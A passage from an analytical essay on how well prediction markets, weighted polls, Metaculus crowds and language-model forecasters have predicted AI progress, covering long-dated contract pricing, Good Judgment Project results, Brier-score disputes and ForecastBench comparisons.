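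Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that the gap is usually small for other degrees of caution, typically within one percentage point when beliefs are spread evenly over a ten-point range. They also tested the theory on a contest in which about 1,320 players gave probabilities for each American football game. Market prices for the same games were close to the players' average belief, though slightly further from 50%. Gjerstad's *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (2005) also argues that realistic caution and plausible beliefs resolve Manski's puzzle.

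The reply works less well for AI. Wolfers and Zitzewitz themselves warn that prices can mislead when they are near $0 or $1, when beliefs are widely dispersed, or when something limits trading. In one of their examples of dispersed beliefs, American consumers in a survey estimated the chance that a stock fund would gain at least 10% in a year. Their answers averaged 31% with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the model's predicted price then depended heavily on how cautious traders were assumed to be. People may well disagree as much about general AI.

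Their model also assumes that the event affects traders' wealth only through the bet. That is reasonable for a football match, but general AI could change people's jobs, their savings and what a dollar buys. A programmer who thinks general AI has a 20% chance of arriving might still pay $0.30 for "yes" as insurance against losing her job. Another trader might pay less than his estimate implies because he expects a dollar to be worth less to him if general AI arrives.

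Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) argues that nobody claimed a price was the average belief, only that it was a good predictor, perhaps the best. That is a fair answer for elections, where readers can check how often contracts priced at $0.60 paid out, but it doesn't help when no similar contracts have resolved. Without such a record, readers have to know what the price measures, and Manski is right that this depends on traders' budgets and attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs.

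### Contracts that pay out years from now

When a market takes years to resolve, its price can differ widely from the probability traders believe, even if they all agree on it. Suppose a "yes" contract pays $1 in ten years if general AI has arrived by then, and a "no" contract pays $1 if it hasn't. A trader believes the probability is 60% and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar in ten years is worth 1/1.05¹⁰ = $0.61 to her now, so "yes" is worth 0.6 × 0.61 = $0.37 and "no" is worth 0.4 × 0.61 = $0.25. She will buy "yes" only below $0.37 and "no" only below $0.25. Since the two prices add up to about $1, "no" costs less than $0.25 only when "yes" costs more than $0.75. If "yes" costs between $0.37 and $0.75, she does better to keep her money invested elsewhere.

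When two people trade, one buys "yes", the other buys "no", and together they must pay the full dollar. If *d* is today's value of a dollar at payout, the buyer of "yes" will pay at most *d* times his probability of the event, and the buyer of "no" will pay at most *d* times her probability that it doesn't happen. These amounts add up to a dollar or more only if his probability of the event exceeds hers by at least 1/*d* − 1.

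| Time until payout | No trade pays for someone at 60% when "yes" costs | How far apart two traders' beliefs must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.57 to $0.62 | 5 points |
| 5 years | $0.47 to $0.69 | 28 points |
| 10 years | $0.37 to $0.75 | 63 points |
| 15 years | $0.29 to $0.81 | No gap is large enough |

If a contract runs longer than about 14 years, someone certain of "yes" and someone certain of "no" would both do better in a savings account that pays 5%. As contracts approach that length, people with moderate views drop out first, so the price reflects the opinions of people at the extremes. Even someone certain that general AI won't arrive within ten years would earn less by correcting a ten-year "yes" price below $0.39 than by keeping the money in savings.

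Such contracts can still trade because some people enjoy betting, some have no better use for the money, and some plan to sell before the contract pays out. But a trader who plans to sell next month is betting on the price then, which may have little to do with when AI arrives.

An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money it holds. If it paid 4% a year on each trader's stake, our trader would stay out only at prices between $0.53 and $0.64, and two traders would need to differ by only 13 points instead of 63. At 5% the range would disappear. The effect depends on how the rate compares with what traders could earn elsewhere, after allowing for the risk that the exchange closes in the meantime. Anyone reading a long-dated price as a probability should therefore check whether the exchange pays interest on open positions as well as on idle cash.

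*Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, a forum post, makes the same complaint about politics, arguing that markets systematically misprice long-horizon questions and that few people trade on them. It reports that the median market moved by only 3 percentage points across nine questions about authoritarian rule in the United States, while experts' ratings of American democracy fell by 14 points out of 100. The problem is plausible, but this comparison doesn't demonstrate it. The experts rated the present state of democracy while the traders priced particular future events, so there is no reason to expect the two numbers to move together.

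Paying interest on traders' stakes doesn't make a market on human extinction informative. If extinction happens, nobody is left to pay or collect the dollar, so "yes" is worthless to hold to the end, even for someone who considers extinction certain. "No" pays in every future in which anyone can spend the money, so it is worth a full dollar, minus the cost of waiting, whatever the trader believes about extinction. We therefore couldn't infer from a low "yes" price how likely traders think extinction is. Contracts on lesser catastrophes have a milder version of this problem, since traders may doubt that the exchange would survive one.

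### Reading a real contract

Real-money exchanges can attract large sums on popular subjects. Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling* (2026) reports that the 2024 US presidential election drew more than $3.5 billion in bets on Polymarket. The market had Donald Trump ahead by 58% to 42%, while most polling forecasters suggested a very close race. A single election can't establish that markets work, though many people took Trump's victory as proof. The market's forecast had a Brier score of 0.18 (lower is better), against 0.25 for a 50% forecast, but a slightly different vote would have given the market the worse score.

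How reliable the price of a contract on general AI is depends on how much money people are offering on that contract near its current price. The billions that people bet on an election don't make it more reliable. If a few hundred dollars would move "yes" from $0.30 to $0.40, the difference between 30% and 40% means very little.

It also matters who decides the outcome. On Manifold this can be the question's creator, who would have a lot of discretion if a contract on "AGI" had loose criteria.

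A contract on which company's model will top a particular ranking next month avoids most of these difficulties, because it pays soon, traders can watch the ranking, and the result leaves little to dispute. Its weakness is that an employee who knows a release date can profit at other traders' expense. The employee's trades make the price more accurate, but outsiders who expect to lose to insiders may stop trading. The price may become a good forecast of next month's ranking, but it is little help in predicting what AI will be able to do in ten years.

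### Markets and polls in randomised experiments

Prediction markets and polling platforms are hard to compare because they have different users and different questions. The Good Judgment Project avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to a market or a poll. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017), more than 2,400 participants forecast 261 events over two seasons. Some traded in an order-book market and were ranked by earnings. Others gave probabilities, alone or in teams, and were ranked by Brier score.

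In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. The advantage was largest at the start of long questions. Pavel Atanasov, writing in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, puts the reduction in error at 10–20%. He suggests several reasons for it:

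- About twenty resolved questions were enough to identify better forecasters and give them more weight.
- Good forecasters revised often and in small steps, which a polling formula can reward before any money changes hands.
- People were poor judges of their own expertise, and a market relies on them to bet more when they know more.

Team members could also talk to each other, while traders worked alone, so part of the advantage may come from discussion. The formula for combining forecasts matters too. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, said prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%. The 2017 result for weighted teams was the opposite, but he may have been referring to simpler averages, which the market did beat.

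Dana and colleagues eliminated the difference between groups by asking the same people for both prices and probabilities. In the project's third season, traders had to state an event's probability before placing an order. The data covered 113 yes/no questions and about 37,000 completed trades. Traders seem to have taken the extra question seriously, since only 16% of orders would have lost money on average if the trader's stated probability were correct.

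| Estimate | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Stated beliefs, simple average | 0.142 |
| Newest 20% of beliefs only | 0.125 |
| Also weighted by past accuracy | 0.109 |
| Also extremised | 0.105 |
| Average of the price and the final belief estimate | 0.105 |

The simple average did much worse than the price. Discarding old answers closed more than half of the gap, and weighting people by past accuracy closed the rest. The market price already reflected both adjustments, since it comes from recent trades and successful traders have more to spend. The final belief estimate scored about 7% better than the price, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.15, standardised effect 0.14).

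The average of prices and beliefs had the same score as beliefs alone, but its advantage over prices was much more consistent. It did better than the price on 85% of the questions, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.004, standardised effect 0.27). So traders had information that the price did not reflect. A market operator could collect this information by adding one question to the order form.

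Timing mattered again, with beliefs more accurate than prices in the first half of a question's life (0.116 against 0.136) and slightly less accurate in the second (0.096 against 0.093). Most of the early advantage of beliefs came from better distinguishing the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The researchers took this as evidence against the explanation that traders didn't want to tie up their funds for months, which should have made early prices badly calibrated. Unmatched orders didn't explain the advantage either. The experiment therefore supports using polls for distant events but doesn't confirm the arithmetic of the ten-year contract. It also can't show how well the same people would have done without a market, because they could see its prices when they stated their beliefs.

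### Choosing better forecasters

Market or poll turned out to matter less than who took part. After each season, the Good Judgment Project invited the top 2% of participants in each group to become superforecasters. In the fourth season it had enough of them to fill both a market and a set of team polls, alongside ordinary crowds more than three times as large. Atanasov and colleagues compared the four groups on 136 questions, using the market-maker design for both markets. The average Brier scores were:

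| | Ordinary crowd | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.108 (404 people) | 0.087 (122 people) |
| Weighted team polls | 0.102 (430 people) | 0.078 (139 people) |

Superforecasters had about a fifth less error than ordinary crowds in both polls and markets (*p* < 0.001). Polls outperformed markets by 6% for ordinary crowds and 10% for superforecasters, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). All these effects are small compared with how much scores vary between questions. The benefit of superforecasters was 0.15 to 0.16 standard deviations, and the benefit of polls was 0.04 to 0.06.

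Much of the remaining gap between the superforecasters' polls and their market arose because the market's prices were not extreme enough. When the researchers extremised the prices (moved them closer to 0 or 1), using a setting that also suited the previous season's data, the market's score improved from 0.087 to 0.081. Another test suggests that accurate forecasts require very few skilled people. A simple average of forecasts from two superforecaster teams, 24 to 28 people, scored 0.088, compared with 0.114 for a simple average of the entire ordinary poll crowd.

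The superforecasters and the ordinary crowd were about equally well calibrated. The superforecasters did better because they gave higher probabilities to events that happened and lower ones to events that didn't. That takes information or judgement that a formula can't add by making the ordinary crowd's probabilities more extreme.

The comparison between markets and polls warrants some caution. The project assigned most ordinary participants at random, but returning superforecasters chose their own system, and 85 of 107 chose polls. If the keenest people preferred to work in teams, the polls had an advantage unrelated to polling. Superforecasters in teams also shared information, so the benefit of selecting them includes the benefit of putting them together.

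Both markets and polls can identify skilled forecasters. Top traders who moved into the superforecaster polls did as well there as newcomers who had qualified through polls. Among ordinary participants, rankings were more consistent in polls, where the correlation between ranks in consecutive seasons was 0.38, compared with 0.20 in markets. This is probably because a single large bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's rank for the season.

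The famous claim that superforecasters' combined forecasts beat those of the US intelligence community by about 30% deserves less trust. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports the figure, but *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of studies, calls the claim a common misconception and points instead to the project's best-performing method of combining forecasts. The intelligence analysts had access to classified information. Their forecasts were combined through a prediction market, according to a remark that AI Impacts quotes, so the 30% reflects both the forecasters' skill and the way each side combined its estimates.

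### Why these results don't settle thin-data questions

Atanasov and colleagues write that crowd forecasts are particularly important where there is little historical data. Their own questions were easier. They were about geopolitics, and half stayed open for 82 days or less. The list in Dana and colleagues includes whether Angela Merkel would win the next German election, whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test before March 2014 and whether an insurgency would begin in Chad within six months. Forecasters could look up earlier elections, tests and insurgencies. Even a question without a close precedent, such as whether Iran would abolish its presidency by May 2014, had a good default answer, because governments rarely make such changes in any period of a few months. Forecasters have no comparable default for what AI will do in ten or twenty years.

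News also arrived while the questions were open. The researchers averaged each question's daily scores, so a crowd could do well by reacting quickly as the answer became clearer. Forecasters on a question about AI in 2040 may wait years for useful news.

We also can't simply extrapolate the finding that polls do better further ahead. In the experiment by Dana and colleagues, the advantage of beliefs over prices grew by about 0.007 for every additional month before the outcome. Over ten years, that would add up to a gap of 0.84, more than three times the 0.25 that someone who knows nothing can score by answering 50% every time. The trend has to flatten somewhere, and we can't tell where from questions that last a few months. The experiment also used only play money. Atanasov himself says that large real-money markets might do better, but on a contract due in ten years, traders would face the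 full cost of having their money tied up.

When everyone has the same few facts, neither a market nor a poll can supply the missing ones. In the earlier example of a crowd split evenly between 75% and 25%, both Manski's model and the cautious one give a price of $0.50 if budgets are equal. This price is steadier than the poll's median, but it would be higher if the forecasters at 75% had more money.

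The benefit of selecting skilled forecasters is the finding most likely to carry over to AI questions, because it held in both markets and polls. But the project used scores from hundreds of questions that resolved within months to select its superforecasters and set the weights in its formulas. Finding out whether people who forecast elections and nuclear tests well also forecast AI well requires scoring them on AI questions.

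## How accurate the Metaculus crowd has been on AI questions

Metaculus has plenty of resolved AI questions, but nobody appears to have published a full analysis of the crowd's accuracy on them since 2023. The newest figures, from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of language models as forecasters, cover only 24 technology questions. The crowd's probabilities were on average 25 percentage points too high on the 16 questions that resolved before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and 8 points too low on the eight that resolved later. One different outcome among those eight would move their average error by 12.5 points, enough to reverse its sign. The best evidence therefore still comes from a 2023 dispute about whether the crowd had done any better than chance.

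### The 2023 dispute

In March 2023, an analysis on a discussion forum compared the crowd's Brier scores across subjects. On Metaculus' track-record page, the community prediction scored 0.126 over all questions but 0.237 in the category "Artificial intelligence". Since answering 50% every time scores 0.25, the analysis described the crowd's AI forecasts as close to random.

Metaculus replied that this category left out many of its AI questions. It combined four category labels and found 64 resolved yes/no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. The community prediction scored 0.207 on these questions, and the now-retired Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182.

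So the two sides differed mainly over which questions to count. The analysis's data contained 33 scored yes/no questions in the narrower category. If those 33 averaged 0.237 and all of them belong to the 64, the other 31 must have averaged about 0.175. Neither selection is clearly better. Metaculus' wider set covers what AI systems can do, but also laws, company funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus warned that a good record across all of these doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

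The score also depends on when the forecast is measured. The figures of 0.126 and 0.237 are averages over the whole time each question was open. By default, Metaculus' page instead scored the final forecast before the question resolved, when the answer is often close to public knowledge. With that setting, the overall score in 2023 was about 0.092.

### Hard questions or an uninformed crowd

A Brier score also depends on how uncertain the events were. A correct probability of *q* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) by the earlier formula, which is zero for a certainty and 0.25 for a coin flip. Metaculus pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will average worse than 0.207 on questions whose probability is between about 29% and 71%. Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder than most, which would partly explain the gap between 0.207 and the crowd's overall score.

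That may well be right, but it gives little reason to rely on the crowd. A reader who wants to know whether something will happen learns little from a forecast near 50%, even if nobody could have done better. Difficulty also depends on who is forecasting. An employee of an AI company may be 95% sure of a release that outsiders put at 50%. We can't tell from the outsiders' score whether the question was hard or they were poorly informed.

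### What 64 questions can establish

Metaculus tested whether a score of 0.207 was compatible with perfect calibration. It simulated the 64 questions many times, letting each resolve Yes with a probability equal to its average community prediction. Although the crowd's probabilities were all correct in these simulations, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The score therefore gives no reason to think the crowd was badly calibrated, but it doesn't show good calibration either, because a score on only 64 questions is compatible with many levels of skill.

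A perfectly calibrated crowd that answers either 30% or 70% to every question should expect a Brier score of 0.21. But over 64 unrelated questions, luck alone would put its average anywhere from about 0.165 to 0.255 in 95% of cases, so it could look no better than someone who always says 50%, which scores 0.25.

Suppose that another crowd also answers 30% or 70%, but picks between them at random. Its expected score would be 0.29, and it would score 0.207 or better less than once in a thousand attempts. So 0.207 is good evidence that the Metaculus crowd knew something about AI, but poor evidence of how much it knew. Both examples assume that the questions are unrelated. In practice, a year of fast AI progress will make Yes more likely on many of them at once, so 64 AI questions provide less evidence than 64 unrelated questions would.

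### Baselines that are easy to beat

Beating a forecast of 50% on every question is a low standard if most questions resolve the same way. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports that about 70% of yes/no questions on the platform's main feed resolve No. Someone who knew only this and answered 30% every time would expect a score of 0.21, almost the same as the crowd's 0.207 on AI, although the two figures cover different questions.

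In the narrower AI category, 36.5% of the yes/no questions in the March 2023 data had resolved Yes. Answering 36.5% to all of them would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd's 0.237, but nobody could have known that percentage in advance. The mechanical rule mentioned earlier, which estimated it from previous questions, scored 0.248 on AI questions, worse than the crowd.

The crowd did better on questions about numbers and dates. Across 88 such questions, Metaculus found that the community prediction had an average error of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for the baseline, a 44% reduction. It measured error with the continuous ranked probability score, after rescaling each question's range to 0–1. When Metaculus resampled the questions to see how much luck could matter, the crowd did as badly as the baseline in less than 0.1% of the samples.

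But this baseline spreads its probability evenly over whatever range the question's author chose. Suppose a question asks how many papers on some topic will appear next month, with a range from 0 to 10,000. Last month there were 1,000, and next month there are 1,100. The even spread scores 0.235. A forecaster who repeats last month's figure scores a much better 0.01, without knowing anything about where the field is heading. If the author had set the range at 500 to 1,500, the even spread would have scored much better.

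Metaculus compared the crowd only with a forecast spread evenly across the range, so its result shows that forecasters could find the plausible part of that range. They may have done so by reading the latest figure off a chart. A more demanding test would compare the crowd with a forecast of "no change" or "the trend continues".

In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a Metaculus tournament with 111 questions about AI progress, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that only about 70% of the final forecasts beat an even spread of probability across the possible outcomes, which is a low standard. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric and date questions on Metaculus (higher is better).

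That comparison is somewhat unfair to the tournament's forecasters. Many of its questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, so forecasters had less news to go on when they made their final predictions. Prieto also scored the Metaculus Prediction rather than the community's median.

### Which way the crowd was wrong

If readers knew whether the crowd tends to expect AI progress too early or too late, they could adjust for it. But for "when will" questions, checking whether events came before or after the dates the crowd gave can suggest a bias where there is none.

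Suppose a crowd correctly forecasts that each of 100 events is equally likely to happen at any time in the next 20 years. Its median date for each event is ten years away. After five years, about 25 of the events will have happened, all at least five years before the median date. An analyst who looks only at resolved questions would wrongly conclude that the crowd had badly underestimated progress, because that analysis leaves out the 75 questions that haven't resolved yet.

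The forecaster Charles Dillon, whose work Metaculus recommends alongside its own, studied the platform's AI questions in 2021. He used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, so that late news couldn't improve the score. Only seven of 41 date questions had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd expected, so he also looked at the probability the crowd had given to each of the 41 events happening by the time of his study.

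| Crowd's probability that the event would have happened | Questions | Events that had happened |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |

Even at the lowest probability in each range, the crowd expected nearly six of the 11 events in the first three rows to happen, but only four did. With the unresolved questions included, the crowd looks slightly too optimistic about the speed of AI instead of much too pessimistic. The numbers are too small to be sure of this, and some commenters thought that one of the unresolved questions in the top row should already have resolved Yes.

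Delays in resolving questions can also distort the record. The person who wrote many of the AI questions told Dillon that he planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks. Eighteen months later he hadn't done so, and the crowd's forecasts on them still had no scores.

Yes/no questions with a fixed deadline are less vulnerable to this problem once the deadline has passed. Dillon looked at 41 such questions that lasted less than a year. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 or 18 of the developments would occur, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a result that low would have a 2.5% probability, but they weren't fully independent. Some developments failed to occur for mundane reasons, for example because nobody had tried to improve on a particular test, or a team that met the technical requirements never submitted its work to a journal.

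The crowd's Brier score on these questions was 0.2027, close to the 0.2032 expected if the same forecasts had been perfectly calibrated. The forecasts leaned towards Yes, but the score alone does not show this.

Dillon found that the crowd's forecasts on 16 numeric questions did not lean toward faster or slower progress, since eight results suggested faster progress than the crowd expected and eight suggested slower. However, only two results fell inside the range to which the crowd gave a 50% chance, when about eight should have. Both of these questions asked how many papers would appear on a topic in a given year, which forecasters could estimate by extending a trend. The crowd was much too confident on the other questions. In one case, demand from cryptocurrency miners had driven up the price of graphics chips and pushed the result far outside the expected range.

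In Prieto's tournament data, forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests of what a system can do) and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new papers. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, the forecasts showed no significant bias when taken together.

Since then, critics have mostly said that forecasters expect too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of predictions by various groups and concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Todd doesn't assess the Metaculus crowd in particular, but the crowd's probabilities on Spiro's few technology questions also went from too high to too low. Anyone who read Dillon's results in 2021 and adjusted the crowd's later AI forecasts towards slower progress would probably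 have made many of them worse. Readers can correct for a bias only if it stays roughly constant, and this one doesn't seem to have.

### Longer questions and larger crowds

Prieto found no relation between the accuracy of a forecast on an AI question and the time from the question's closing to its resolution, though we might expect forecasts to be worse when the answer is further away. The number of forecasters made no visible difference either. In the March 2023 data, both correlations with the Brier score on AI questions were below 0.1.

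These results are weaker than they seem. The March 2023 correlations came from 33 questions, too few to detect a correlation much smaller than 0.35. Prieto mainly compared questions with horizons of less than one year to questions with horizons of about two years, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly accuracy declines over ten years. In 2023, Metaculus had only eight yes/no questions across all subjects with a forecast from five years before resolution.

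The lack of an effect from crowd size is less surprising. Questions in Prieto's tournament had between 25 and 100 forecasters. If their errors correlated at 0.1, a crowd of 100 would be about as informative as nine independent forecasters, and a crowd of 25 about as informative as seven. At 0.3, both would be about as informative as three. Few tests could detect differences that small. Crowd size also mostly reflects how popular a question is.

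### Language models catch up with the best human forecasters

People made most of the forecasts in these records before they had capable language models to consult. Models now compete directly with human forecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model on ForecastBench, a regularly updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had caught up.

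A program generates half of ForecastBench's questions by filling in templates with regularly published data, such as share prices. The other half come from the forecasting platforms Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The difference between its accuracy and the superforecasters' was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.41), but this doesn't show that they are equally accurate. On the questions from forecasting platforms, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median.

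Good Judgment disputes what this means in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* and in *Not So Fast*, its later reply to the July announcement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but several of its objections concern facts that anyone can check. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update them. The models have since answered different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty to compare the two groups. The institute itself says this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

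Good Judgment also raised the possibility of copying. On questions from forecasting platforms, participants see a recent market price or crowd forecast before they answer. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

*The Copier Line* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum author Dominus, calculates the score a participant would get by copying the prices they were shown. That score is about 70.9 on ForecastBench's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher. Cassi's system scored 5.7 points more than copying would, and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 4.7 points more.

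ForecastBench's own simple models scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 on the same questions without it. Without the price, they were barely better than a coin flip, and with it they still did worse than if they had copied it. The best systems use newer models and do their own research, so they may depend on the price much less. But for most entries, a good score on these questions mainly reflects the accuracy of the human crowd that produced the price.

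Metaculus runs a test that avoids this problem by hiding the human forecasts from the bots. In early 2026, ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals were ahead by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% interval from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 ahead. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the bots gave the actual outcome 50%, a 20-point lead would mean the professionals gave it roughly 61%, and a 1.25-point lead would mean they gave it 50.6%. This test is probably the better evidence that the gap has nearly closed, because both teams forecast the same questions at almost the same time.

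In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, the platform's seasonal open tournament, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to an *Economist* article reprinted by the Hindustan Times. A man in Texas said he had built the winning bot in under 150 hours. The article notes that entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI firms, likewise compares Cup results to exhibition matches.

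### Whether models make the crowd less independent

The community prediction excludes bots by default, but models can still influence it through the people who consult them. Telling the Future reports that top forecasters already use AI for research and analysis. Thousands of people may make more similar errors if they consult the same few models.

Spiro tested how similar the models' errors are by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. He subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from each probability, and the resulting errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between models. Three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones under the formula for correlated errors given earlier, though Spiro puts the figure at 1.3. All three also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

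A high correlation between the models' errors doesn't by itself show that they make the same mistakes, because their errors on each question are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two people answer 40% or 60% by each flipping their own coin, on questions that resolve Yes half of the time. Their answers are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because the unpredictable outcome accounts for most of both errors. Asking more models can't remove that uncertainty, so Spiro is right that three models add little to one. The models' shared tendency to overestimate is better evidence that they make the same mistakes.

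Spiro then looked for signs that these mistakes had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared, he compared the last community prediction before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. The crowd tended to move towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20, but both the crowd and the models also tended to be closer to the eventual outcome. After he allowed for this, the crowd had closed only about 2% of the gap between its earlier forecast and the models' answers (95% interval −3% to 7%).

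This is weak evidence that the crowd has stayed independent. Spiro calculates that his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he measured. A bigger problem is that he compared the second set of forecasts with answers from later models, which the forecasters could not have consulted. Those forecasts date from about two months after ChatGPT's launch, before OpenAI released GPT-4. We can infer almost nothing from the result about what forecasters do in 2026, now that the models are good enough to win tournaments.

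Similar errors needn't come from copying, either. Before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models overestimated the likelihood of events in much the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87 across five categories. Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from human writing. If so, a forecaster who asks a model for a second opinion may get an answer based on the same assumptions as her own. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT, but with so few categories and questions, that could easily be chance.

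Consulting AI models could make each forecaster more accurate but the crowd less accurate, because forecasters' errors could become more correlated. The variance of a large crowd's average is roughly *ρ*σ², where σ² is the variance of each person's error and *ρ* is the correlation between errors. If models halved each person's variance but raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3, the crowd's variance would rise by half, from 0.1σ² to 0.15σ². If the correlation rose only to 0.15, the crowd's variance would fall to 0.075σ². Nobody has measured how individual variance or correlation has changed on Metaculus.

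In the early 2026 tournament, teams of two to ten bots did somewhat better than the best bot alone, but performance declined as teams grew beyond ten. Metaculus attributes the decline to the weaker bots that joined the larger teams.

### Whether the parity extends to questions with little data

None of these comparisons has tested the models over long periods on questions with little data. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and the questions in the professionals' contest resolved between January and May 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that ForecastBench's resolved questions are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

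The Forecasting Research Institute considers the platform questions a better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgement about new, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that these include questions about whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can look up past results for both. Dominus also found that about half of the platform questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd was already nearly certain of the answers. The superforecasters' score in this part of the benchmark comes from only 57 questions.

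According to Telling the Future, a model's main advantage is that it can do a week's research in half an hour and base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. This helps when past cases exist but are tedious to find, and much less when there are hardly any, as with the automation of AI research. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI firm Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than models over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

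Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI systems now equal top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But he calls AI progress an anomaly that both keep underestimating, though he notes that some experts disagree. For example, he counts it as a failure that top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics) during 2026.

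People also seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench human baseline by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. Five months later, the institute could no longer distinguish the best systems from that baseline.

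## Forecasts of AI progress that have been scored

The superforecasters who predicted that AI would not match them until 2028 had underestimated it before. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts to predict how well AI systems would do on four measures of ability, and both groups underestimated the systems' performance.

Two later projects, an online survey about the year 2025 and a standing panel of experts, have also produced AI forecasts that can now be checked. In all three projects, people answered the same questions at about the same time, and the organisers recorded who they were. This makes it possible to compare kinds of forecaster with each other and with simple rules such as extending a trend line.

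### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months with 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of discussion and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* adds that they competed in teams for money prizes, and that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree. The main subject was catastrophes, up to human extinction, but many questions were about more ordinary developments. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

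Of the 172 questions, 38 have known answers. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On the four AI measures, each group gave these probabilities to what happened, which for a test score presumably means a score at least that high:

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
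| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One surprise at these odds would mean little, but there were four. If the results were unrelated, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But an AI system that is good at competition problems will probably do well on exams too. If the results were linked as closely as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The experts did better either way, but they gave the combined outcome 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters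 if the results were unrelated, and less than four times as much if they were linked this closely.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH by June 2022. The median forecast was 12.7%, and the actual result was 50.3%. The tournament's forecasts closed four months after that result, so participants could have taken it into account, but their MATH forecasts were still too low.

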